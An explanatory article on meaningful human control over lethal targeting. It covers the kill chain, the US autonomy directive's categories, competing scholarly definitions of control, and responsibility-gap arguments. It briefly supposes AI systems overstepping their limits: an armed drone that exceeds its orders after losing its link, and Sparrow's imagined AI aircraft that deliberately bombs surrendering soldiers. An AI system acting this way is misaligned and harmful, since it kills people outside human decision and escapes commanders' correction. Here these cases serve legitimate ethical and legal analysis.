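# Meaningful human control over lethal targeting, and the idea that humans and machines compete for it

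## Semi-autonomous weapons and the people who approve their targets

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be theirs. Diplomats, lawyers and soldiers mostly raise it when they discuss autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. It applies equally to a more common arrangement, in which machines find, rank or track targets and a person approves the strike. That approval may be a real decision, or it may be nominal oversight, in which the person formally approves the strike but could not realistically judge or stop it.

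### One strike, from sensor to impact

The United States armed forces break a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers often call this sequence the kill chain. The list of steps goes back to General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force Chief of Staff, who predicted in October 1996 that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moves on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

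The following strike is invented, but its steps come from the U.S. Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) and from *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*.

In the find step, a surveillance drone crosses a district where planners expect mobile missile launchers, and its camera picks up a long vehicle under some trees. The vehicle is still only an "emerging target", and the staff may discard it, enter it on the no-strike list, keep watching it, hand it to the slower planning process or pursue it at once. In the fix step, they turn more sensors on the vehicle until they have a positive identification and a position accurate enough for a weapon. They also estimate how long the launcher will stay exposed, which sets the pace for everything afterwards. The sensors then track the launcher. If they lose it, the staff will probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find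 it again.

The decision to attack is made in the fourth step, confusingly also called "target". Staff check that destroying the launcher serves the commander's objectives, that the law of war and the rules of engagement permit the attack, and that no restriction protects the site. They choose a weapon and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, and someone with the authority approves the engagement. According to Air Force doctrine, this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements. In the engage step, the order goes to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it, while checks on the target's identity continue. Afterwards, staff use sensors to look for the impact and make a first estimate of the damage. A confirmed miss may lead to a second attack.

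The joint doctrine describes finding, fixing, tracking and assessing as heavy on intelligence and sensors, and targeting and engaging as heavy on labour and decisions. Machines can work in all six steps. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lets even a semi-autonomous weapon acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide itself in the last stretch of flight. The directive reserves only target selection for a person, and defines it as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

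Control over a strike is usually shared by several people, who act at different times. Planners normally start detailed work on a day's air missions 72 hours ahead. Once the joint force commander has approved those missions, authority to engage passes down to the crews. A fleeting target may leave only minutes for the whole sequence, in which case Air Force doctrine is that staff should carry out the steps simultaneously. Under Department of Defense doctrine, the approval process is expected to be "much abbreviated" when a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon. Even with small drones, several people are involved. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington count three to six people behind one first-person-view drone strike in Ukraine: pilots, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer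 who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. The officer who approves a strike therefore relies on identifications that other people, or software, made earlier.

### The directive's categories and the loop

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, not by how sophisticated the machine is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the directive's categories to the more popular terms human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

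| Category in Directive 3000.09 | What the weapon does once activated | Usual loop term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | In the loop: a person must approve each engagement |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Selects and engages targets itself, while an operator can step in and end an engagement | On the loop: a person can only veto |
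| Autonomous weapon system | Selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Out of the loop: a person has no part after activation |

The loop terms do not appear in the directive and match its categories only loosely. The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, because the weapon still selects the target even if an operator can veto it. A weapon can also be semi-autonomous without a human approving each engagement, since an operator may select a whole group of targets and leave the weapon to engage its members.

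Much then depends on what makes a group specific. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla, and it rules out a general class such as one model of tank. Noah Tan tests this wording in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, with a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. It is unclear from the definition whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks such a search would arguably break the link to the commander's original judgment.

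Officials also use the vocabulary loosely. A Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. It lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons, and its standard is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this standard calls for broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but not manual control.

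An observer also cannot tell from the hardware alone whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. A 2021 United Nations report said that government forces in Libya used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Either account could be true of the same drone, depending on how the soldiers had set it up.

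### What "semi-autonomous" covers

Suppose a crew fires a homing missile at a warship it has identified. With nobody steering it, the missile flies to where the ship should be, switches on its seeker and locks on to what it detects. The directive counts such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous when the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the probability that only the chosen target is within the seeker's reach at that moment. The crew chooses the target before launch, relying on a forecast of what the seeker will detect. If a ferry has since sailed into the seeker's field of view, the missile may hit the ferry. Whether the missile counts as semi-autonomous depends as much on the crew's intention as on the engineering. If the crew sent the same missile to hunt any vessel of a given type, it would no longer meet the definition.

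Radio jamming can cut operators off from a weapon after they have selected its target. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that can wait over an area before diving into its target. According to Just Security, earlier versions could pursue a selected target after the data link had failed, though a human pilot flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. Unlike the missile crew, these operators saw their targets late in the attack. But once the link fails, they can no longer call off the attack, and the software may determine which aircraft in the selected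 group the drone hits.

In a third arrangement, the machine proposes the target. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and Tan judges that the drone can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. Policy and system design therefore restrict a potentially autonomous weapon to semi-autonomous use. On paper this is the tightest control of the three, because the link works, the operator can refuse, and every engagement needs consent. However, the missile crew had to work out for themselves that the ship was a target, while the Altius operator responds to a proposal. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires only that an operator selected the target. It sets no minimum for how long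 the operator looked, what the operator could see, or how often the operator refuses.

### Weapons and decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not itself release a weapon. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting, is one example. Directive 3000.09 excludes unguided munitions and systems that are not weapon systems. Suppose a program finds and ranks buildings to attack, an officer approves the list and a pilot drops unguided bombs on them. The directive would not apply to any part of that attack, but the law of war and ordinary targeting doctrine would still bind the officer and the pilot.

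Bondar and Mande want to move this boundary. They argue in the CSIS paper that the lethal decision is increasingly made in the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike, and that a definition limited to the drone or the missile misses it. They would count as an autonomous weapon any "agent", in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition would cover a fully automated kill chain, but it is less clear whether it would cover a program that only recommends targets. They write that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall within the directive's scope, but their definition keeps the words about human intervention, and on a strict reading those words would exclude the program if a person had to approve its recommendations, even with one click.

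### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every category of weapon. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out its main rules on attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but US targeting doctrine requires staff to check every target against the law of war.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Shape may therefore be enough to identify a tank as a military objective, but whether a man beside a truck is protected can depend on what he is doing there.

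Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. In US practice, a collateral damage estimate informs this judgment. Software can help produce the estimate, but the estimate covers only the expected harm to civilians. The military advantage of destroying a launcher today, for example, depends on the commander's plans.

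The duty of precaution applies before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hardest to meet when a drone has lost its link or a missile is already in flight, because nobody can act on new information. For these weapons, nearly all the precautions have to be taken before launch.

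### Two questions, and the evidence that bears on them

Two officers can approve the same strike on the same recommendation with very different degrees of oversight. One has watched the footage, knows why the software flagged the building and can refuse without penalty. The other has a few seconds to judge a coloured box on a screen, with forty more waiting. Both are in the loop, and the weapon may be semi-autonomous in both cases, so these categories do not distinguish real oversight from nominal oversight.

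The cases above do not fit well with the idea that people and machines compete for control. This zero-sum framing assumes that people must lose whatever a machine gains in capability or authority. The loop vocabulary suggests the same thing, since it moves the human from in the loop, to on it, to out of it as the machine takes over. Terminal guidance adds to what a machine does, but it may also make the strike land where the operator intended. A decision-support system leaves all the formal authority with the officer, who may still end up judging very little. In a March 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated identification, tracking and engagement can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. However, a more accurate weapon can still be used to carry out a decision that nobody has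 properly examined.

Philosophers and lawyers can work out what control consists of and why it would be wrong for an officer's approval to be a mere formality, but their arguments cannot establish how often it is one. Researchers can run experiments that vary the time available, the workload or the machine's error rate to measure automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its silence, without checking it properly. But the volunteers in these experiments don't kill anyone and rarely work under threat.

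Accident inquiries examine real crews and real weapons, sometimes second by second. But they take place because something went wrong, so they provide little evidence of how often crews catch an error in time. Reporting from recent wars comes closest to present practice, but much of it relies on anonymous sources and on official statements that outsiders cannot check. Surveys measure what the public and military officers find acceptable, not whether control exists. Texts from governments, companies and treaty talks record what each party has promised or demanded, but readers need the other evidence to judge whether anyone follows them when a target appears on the screen.

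## Definitions of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on legal controls over weapons. A few weeks earlier, a defence minister had assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". Article 36 compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note that described a drone that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor. The ministry thought that letting the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal.

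The group Article 36 objected that "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. Even a fully autonomous weapon would fly with mission parameters that a human had set, so a government could promise human control and still use one. The group therefore added the word "meaningful" and listed three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's effects and the reason for proposing a particular object as a target. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but a weapon that moves on to further attacks, each needing fresh consideration, is no longer under meaningful control.

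The phrase spread quickly. Later in 2013 Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that human beings should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. In May 2014 meaningful human control was a major theme when states first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum for these talks. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control*. But many speakers had begun to leave out the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the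 UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pointed out that the phrase could then mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. Competing definitions still differ on which of these humans should control.

### Roff and Moyes: control over each attack

Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, developed the requirements for delegates to the April 2016 CCW meeting. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not substantively in control.

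They name four key elements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, which includes failing safely and letting ordinary users find out what goals it is pursuing. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. Someone must act while that information is still relevant, and there must be a way to intervene in time. Finally, the commander and the organisations that produced the weapon and the information must be accountable.

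Predictability depends on the surroundings as much as on the weapon. In a companion paper, Article 36 (2016) argued that in equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation always means less control. People enter and leave the area, and the commander's aims may change. A commander who sends a munition over a village for six hours therefore has less control than one who sends the same munition for six minutes.

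Roff and Moyes also insist that control belongs at the tactical level. Approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks within it. They infer this from Additional Protocol I, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They worry that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack". If an army could call a week-long sweep by a hundred drones a single attack, one legal judgment at the start would cover every strike that followed, and the army could still claim to have complied with the law.

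They acknowledge that the law does not define how far apart in space or time the parts of one attack may be. They also do not say how much information or predictability is enough, which they regard as a political decision. Some soldiers would also object that this kind of control gives up too much. A contributor to the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* accepted that Article 36's positive action by an operator would count as meaningful control, but objected that it would negate an advantage of autonomy, namely removing slow and error-prone human decisions from this stage.

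### Horowitz and Scharre: control as soldiers already exercise it

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, examined how people use weapons today and concluded that meaningful control has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
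- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control.

To show what these components exclude, Horowitz and Scharre imagine a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea at what or why. They contrast this with a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, knows the target entirely through sensors and computers, and fires a missile that guides itself. They consider the pilot to be in meaningful control because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the weapon, the potential targets and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. In their view, a person can decide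 quickly and depend on machines and still have meaningful control.

They also let people rely on each other. A pilot who bombs a planned target need not have identified it personally, as long as the people who did are responsible for that part of the decision. But they add that relying on others does not mean trusting them blindly.

Horowitz and Scharre argued mainly against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which had proposed much stricter standards in 2014. ICRAC wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to suspend the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If control in ICRAC's sense has almost never existed in war, its absence does little to distinguish autonomous weapons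 from earlier ones.

This is a good argument against demanding perfect awareness, but it makes their standard rather conservative. At least 30 countries by then had automatic defences against missiles and rockets, in which people set the rules, switch the system on and supervise it but do not approve each shot. Their standard counts these defences as controlled. It is hard to show that an accepted practice is deficient using a definition fitted to accepted practice. They also leave open whether meaningful human control only helps soldiers follow existing law or is an additional legal requirement. If it is additional, a weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be illegal.

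### Sharkey's levels of supervisory control

Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, who chaired ICRAC, kept the stricter standard and gave it a basis in psychology. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he distinguishes quick, automatic reasoning from slow deliberation. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt, invents causes and intentions, tends to accept suggestions and ignores missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle may look like a hostile fighter, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats. Deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it takes attention, and stress or time pressure easily disrupts it.

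Sharkey then adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machines:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

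He considers level 1 ideal. Level 2 could be acceptable if the operator really deliberates, although a ranked list may tempt people to take the top entry. He rejects the other three, including level 3, which is what most people mean by a human in the loop. His reason is automation bias, and he cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles. Operators at level 3 were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. He adds that at level 4 the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, which undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians.

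Sharkey derives five necessary conditions from this. The commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area, be able to perceive and react to changes since the attack was planned, take an active cognitive part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

The levels and the conditions can give different assessments of the same decision. An operator who studies a single proposed target for an hour, with live video and an abort button, could meet all five conditions at level 3. An operator who picks from a list of ten targets in five seconds is at level 2 but meets hardly any of them. The conditions are therefore the better test of control, and the levels mainly indicate where control is likely to fail. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules that make the required level depend on circumstances. The "if" part specifies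 the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its tasks, and the "then" part specifies the level of human control that the law would require. Such rules could, for instance, require closer control over a drone above a town than over a ship's missile defences.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), of Delft University of Technology, approach control through moral responsibility. They draw on "guidance control", a concept John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain how people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes. Liu and Xu (2025) summarise its two requirements in *Human-controllable AI*. The mechanism that produces the action must recognise and respond to reasons, especially strong ones, and it must be the person's own. A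 driver who would brake for a child in the road has guidance control, but a driver having a seizure does not.

When someone acts through an autonomous system, part of the mechanism that leads to the action is in the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore turn guidance control into two conditions for designers. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

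A homing missile may hit a ferry instead of the warship its crew selected. The crew has a strong moral reason not to hit the ferry, but a seeker that cannot tell the two ships apart does not track that reason, however carefully the crew chose the warship. A seeker that recognises the ferry and turns away would track it better, although the machine would be doing more on its own. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven believe that designers can and should combine greater autonomy with human control.

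"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" argues that having a human in the loop is not enough. The person might influence only a minor part of the process, lack information or options, or be unable to respond properly under the circumstances. The paper's own conditions, tracking and tracing, are hard to apply. Engineers can test whether a seeker avoids ferries, but it is much less clear how they would test whether a system responds to the reasons that make civilian harm excessive. The paper also presents the two conditions as necessary, so a system could meet both and still not be under meaningful human control.

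### Control through planning, design and testing

Other accounts place control in the decisions made before the approval. Roorda (2015) argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* that states could lawfully use weapons without direct human input in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and humans kept making the critical decisions about when and how to use them. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, studied NATO's process by attending targeting courses and exercises and speaking with more than fifty military practitioners.

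Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes a six-phase targeting cycle. Before it begins, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, approves broad sets of targets. The force commander then turns political goals into military objectives. Staff analyse, vet, validate, nominate and prioritise individual targets, and other specialists match each one to a weapon or a non-lethal measure. Intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work. People therefore make choices about a target in several phases, often long before anyone handles a weapon. Ekelhof prefers to discuss "autonomous targeting" rather than autonomous weapons. Better software could increase human control by helping people understand the situation, or reduce it if militaries neglect how the software affects their decisions.

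A planned strike still requires judgment during the mission. In *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof describes an F-16 carrying GPS-guided bombs to a military compound. The target is planned, but the situation can change on the way, so the crew must still go through the six steps of the kill chain. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

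Cummings, who flew fighters for the US Navy before becoming a professor of robotics, wants to replace control at the moment of attack with "meaningful human certification". In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she gives two examples of human failure. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse and reviewers missed the error. In 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Cummings doubts that pilots can exercise much control while flying the aircraft, watching for missiles and making decisions under stress. She thinks the most meaningful control lies in deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

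Certification would have two layers. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate and set the conditions of attack. The weapon's makers and military buyers would then have to prove through rigorous testing that it identifies and engages such targets better than humans would in similar circumstances. Cummings thinks a Tomahawk missile already meets this standard against a well-mapped building. In 2019 she judged machine-learning vision far too unreliable for moving or unexpected targets, but thought militaries would be obliged to use such a weapon if it ever proved better than humans. She recognised that certification would be difficult because engineers did not know how to test machine-learning systems for errors in unforeseen conditions.

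*Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, a legal scholar's article in Just Security, gives a related account. It argues that developers exercise judgment when they choose training data and design the interface, commanders when they limit the area, duration and targets of a mission, and operators when they guide, observe and terminate the system. Operators may have the least control of the three, since fatigue, information overload and machine speed can make their intervention "more symbolic than substantive".

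Roff and Moyes would agree that control starts with design and training, but they argue that these earlier decisions prepare a commander to judge a particular attack and cannot replace that judgment. Cummings would let certification replace the commander's judgment wherever the weapon has proved more reliable than people. Ekelhof shows how much happens before the attack but offers no threshold below which the whole process would no longer be under human control.

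### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command". They argue that control implies close supervision, which slows autonomous systems and may be impossible when an enemy jams communications. Their model is mission command, an approach with Prussian roots in which a commander sets out the purpose, method and desired end state of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out. S. Kate Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, when she proposed directives that would fix a machine's permitted actions in advance, much as patients leave instructions for their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues would instead delegate authority to the machine within the commander's intent.

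In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle takes a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 percent. The vehicle requests guidance, but its message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour while it is under way, because it serves the purpose of the mission.

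The example is attractive partly because the vehicle is saving someone. If an armed drone lost its link and exceeded its limits to serve the commander's intent, it might attack something no one had considered. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. They look for accountability in the norms and controls of the whole military unit, and believe that a chain of human decisions always leads back to someone. Tracing that chain can establish who sent the drone, but not whether that person foresaw the attack.

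### One approval under nine accounts

Suppose a program combines drone video with intercepted radio signals and proposes a strike on a parked van that it labels an enemy command vehicle. An operator at a headquarters sees the van's position, the label and a confidence score, but neither the video nor the intercepts. The operator has 20 seconds to approve or veto the strike and approves it. No weapon would have fired without that approval, and a log records the operator's name. The example doesn't specify how well the program did in testing or whether anyone else had checked the van.

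| Account | Is the strike under meaningful control? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No | The operator acts and may be accountable, but does not know why the program proposed the van |
| Roff and Moyes | No | The operator lacks accurate information about the context and cannot question the program |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Only if other people have verified the van | The operator alone cannot ensure that the strike is lawful, but may rely on responsible colleagues |
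| Sharkey | No | This is level 3, without full awareness or enough time to deliberate |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Undecided | The program must respond to moral reasons, and somebody in the chain must understand it |
| Ekelhof | Undecided | The answer depends on the whole targeting process |
| Cummings | Only after certification | A person must have certified the target, and the system must have outperformed humans in testing |
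| Just Security | Undecided | Developers and commanders may have built in enough judgment, but the operator adds little |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Possibly | The strike must fall within the commander's intent and limits |

The operator's approval alone does not amount to meaningful human control under any of the accounts. The operator can stop the strike but has no basis for deciding whether to do so, which makes the approval nominal oversight. Under some accounts, there might still be meaningful control, but only because of someone else's work.

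If the operator had the video, the intercepts and ten minutes, the arrangement would probably satisfy Article 36 and Roff and Moyes. It might also meet Sharkey's conditions, although he would still class it as level 3. If analysts had instead verified the van an hour earlier, Horowitz and Scharre would let the operator rely on them, as a pilot relies on planners. But a family could have climbed into the van since then, and an operator without the video would not notice. Someone else would have to be watching, with enough time and authority to stop the strike.

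### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that only appears to solve the problem. Ekelhof wrote in 2019 that nobody knew what it meant in practice, and Cummings called it ill-defined and possibly a red herring. The CCW's expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is hardly more precise.

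In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2026, Arthur Holland Michel proposes "mindful" control instead of "meaningful" control. Holland Michel (2026) objects that some people think meaningful control requires a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer can exercise it by writing targeting code years earlier. Holland Michel also finds the term too passive, because a military can install a kill switch that nobody intends to use. Under mindful control, the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and knows when bias, tiredness or a lack of information is affecting the decision. An interface could support this by making the user check other sources for nearby civilians before approving an attack. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user had been attentive and had questioned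 the machine's advice.

The proposal has a clear advantage in the case of the van, because a mindful operator would realise that a label and a score were not enough and would veto the strike. However, attention is hard to verify from a log, and a military that expects an approval every 20 seconds may not tolerate operators who keep refusing. "Mindful" would also need a threshold. Holland Michel suggests judging users against a "reasonable standard of mindfulness", which adds another term open to interpretation, and concedes that it may be too late to change the vocabulary.

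Article 36 answered the complaint that "meaningful" is vague in 2016, arguing that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until states agreed on the form of control they required. The group preferred "meaningful" because it is general and suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. Roff and Moyes treat the word mainly as a placeholder for the definition that negotiators still have to work out.

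Initial vagueness is not a sufficient reason to reject a standard such as meaningful human control, because law often works with open terms. Courts require drivers and doctors to take "reasonable" care without fully defining it, and the standard gradually becomes more definite as judges decide cases and compare new ones with old. The word "excessive" in the rule of proportionality is just as open. Article 36 observed in 2013 that nobody can state exactly where harm to civilians becomes excessive, and that people develop the law by arguing over its terms, acting within it and responding to what others do.

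But this process needs cases that people can examine. Negligence law has open courts and published judgments, whereas militaries keep most of their targeting decisions secret. Armed forces could end up defining "meaningful" through their own practice because outsiders never see enough to object. Roff and Moyes fear the same for the word "attack", and the danger is a good reason to write specific elements into rules instead of waiting for practice to supply them.

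Drawing on earlier reviews, Hepworth and colleagues list four features that existing definitions share: trained operators with clear information, the means and time to intervene, a well-tested and predictable system, and accountability throughout the system's life. Negotiators could accept all four and still disagree about the van, because the list does not settle whether the person who approves the strike must know why the software chose that target.

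## Moral and legal arguments against nominal oversight

The operator who approved the strike on the van did not know why the software had chosen it. There are three main arguments that this is wrong. The first is that if the van was civilian, perhaps nobody is fairly to blame. The second is that the people inside may have died without anyone really deciding to kill them. The third is that nobody may have made the judgments that the law requires before an attack. Philosophers and lawyers developed these arguments mostly against fully autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how far they apply when a person has formally approved the strike.

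### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such a gap in *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with a later Article 36 paper. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Its software may, for example, have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face the charge when the aircraft does it.

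He starts from the just war principle that someone must be able to bear responsibility for the deaths a war causes. He argues that an army that ignores this principle treats its enemies "like vermin", and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then considers three candidates for bearing that responsibility.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it will eventually make choices they could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

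A commanding officer who sends a weapon accepts a risk, as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison holds as long as the weapon is merely unpredictable. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, however, the officer would be punished for a decision he or she did not control.

The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. It could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war instead of a soldier would bring no moral gain.

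Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. An army could decree that the commanding officer always answers for the machine, but that would sometimes be unjust to the officer. Holding no one responsible would be unjust to the victims, so Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

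Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also use the case of the child soldiers to attack the argument. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving dangerous tools to someone who is not competent to use them is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for the result. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, similarly argues that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons.

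Simpson and Müller accept a smaller gap in responsibility. If engineers build a bridge to the required standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Weapons will also sometimes fail under conditions that nobody had a duty to prepare for. They think this can be permissible if the weapon distributes risk fairly, and they make governments responsible for regulating how such weapons are designed and built.

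### Command responsibility and honest mistakes

Under the criminal law doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that the doctrine presupposes a crime, which a machine cannot commit because it has no guilty mind. If the people who programmed and operated the machine also lacked intent, knowledge or recklessness, the harm was an accident, and the doctrine does not make the commander liable for failing to prevent it.

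If an operator did commit a crime, command responsibility applies as usual. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Orić case that prosecutors need not name the culprit if they can show that he belonged to a group under the commander's control. Heller therefore expects machines to create few responsibility gaps that human soldiers do not. He argues that a soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for a tank is not guilty of a war crime either, even if the mistake was grossly negligent.

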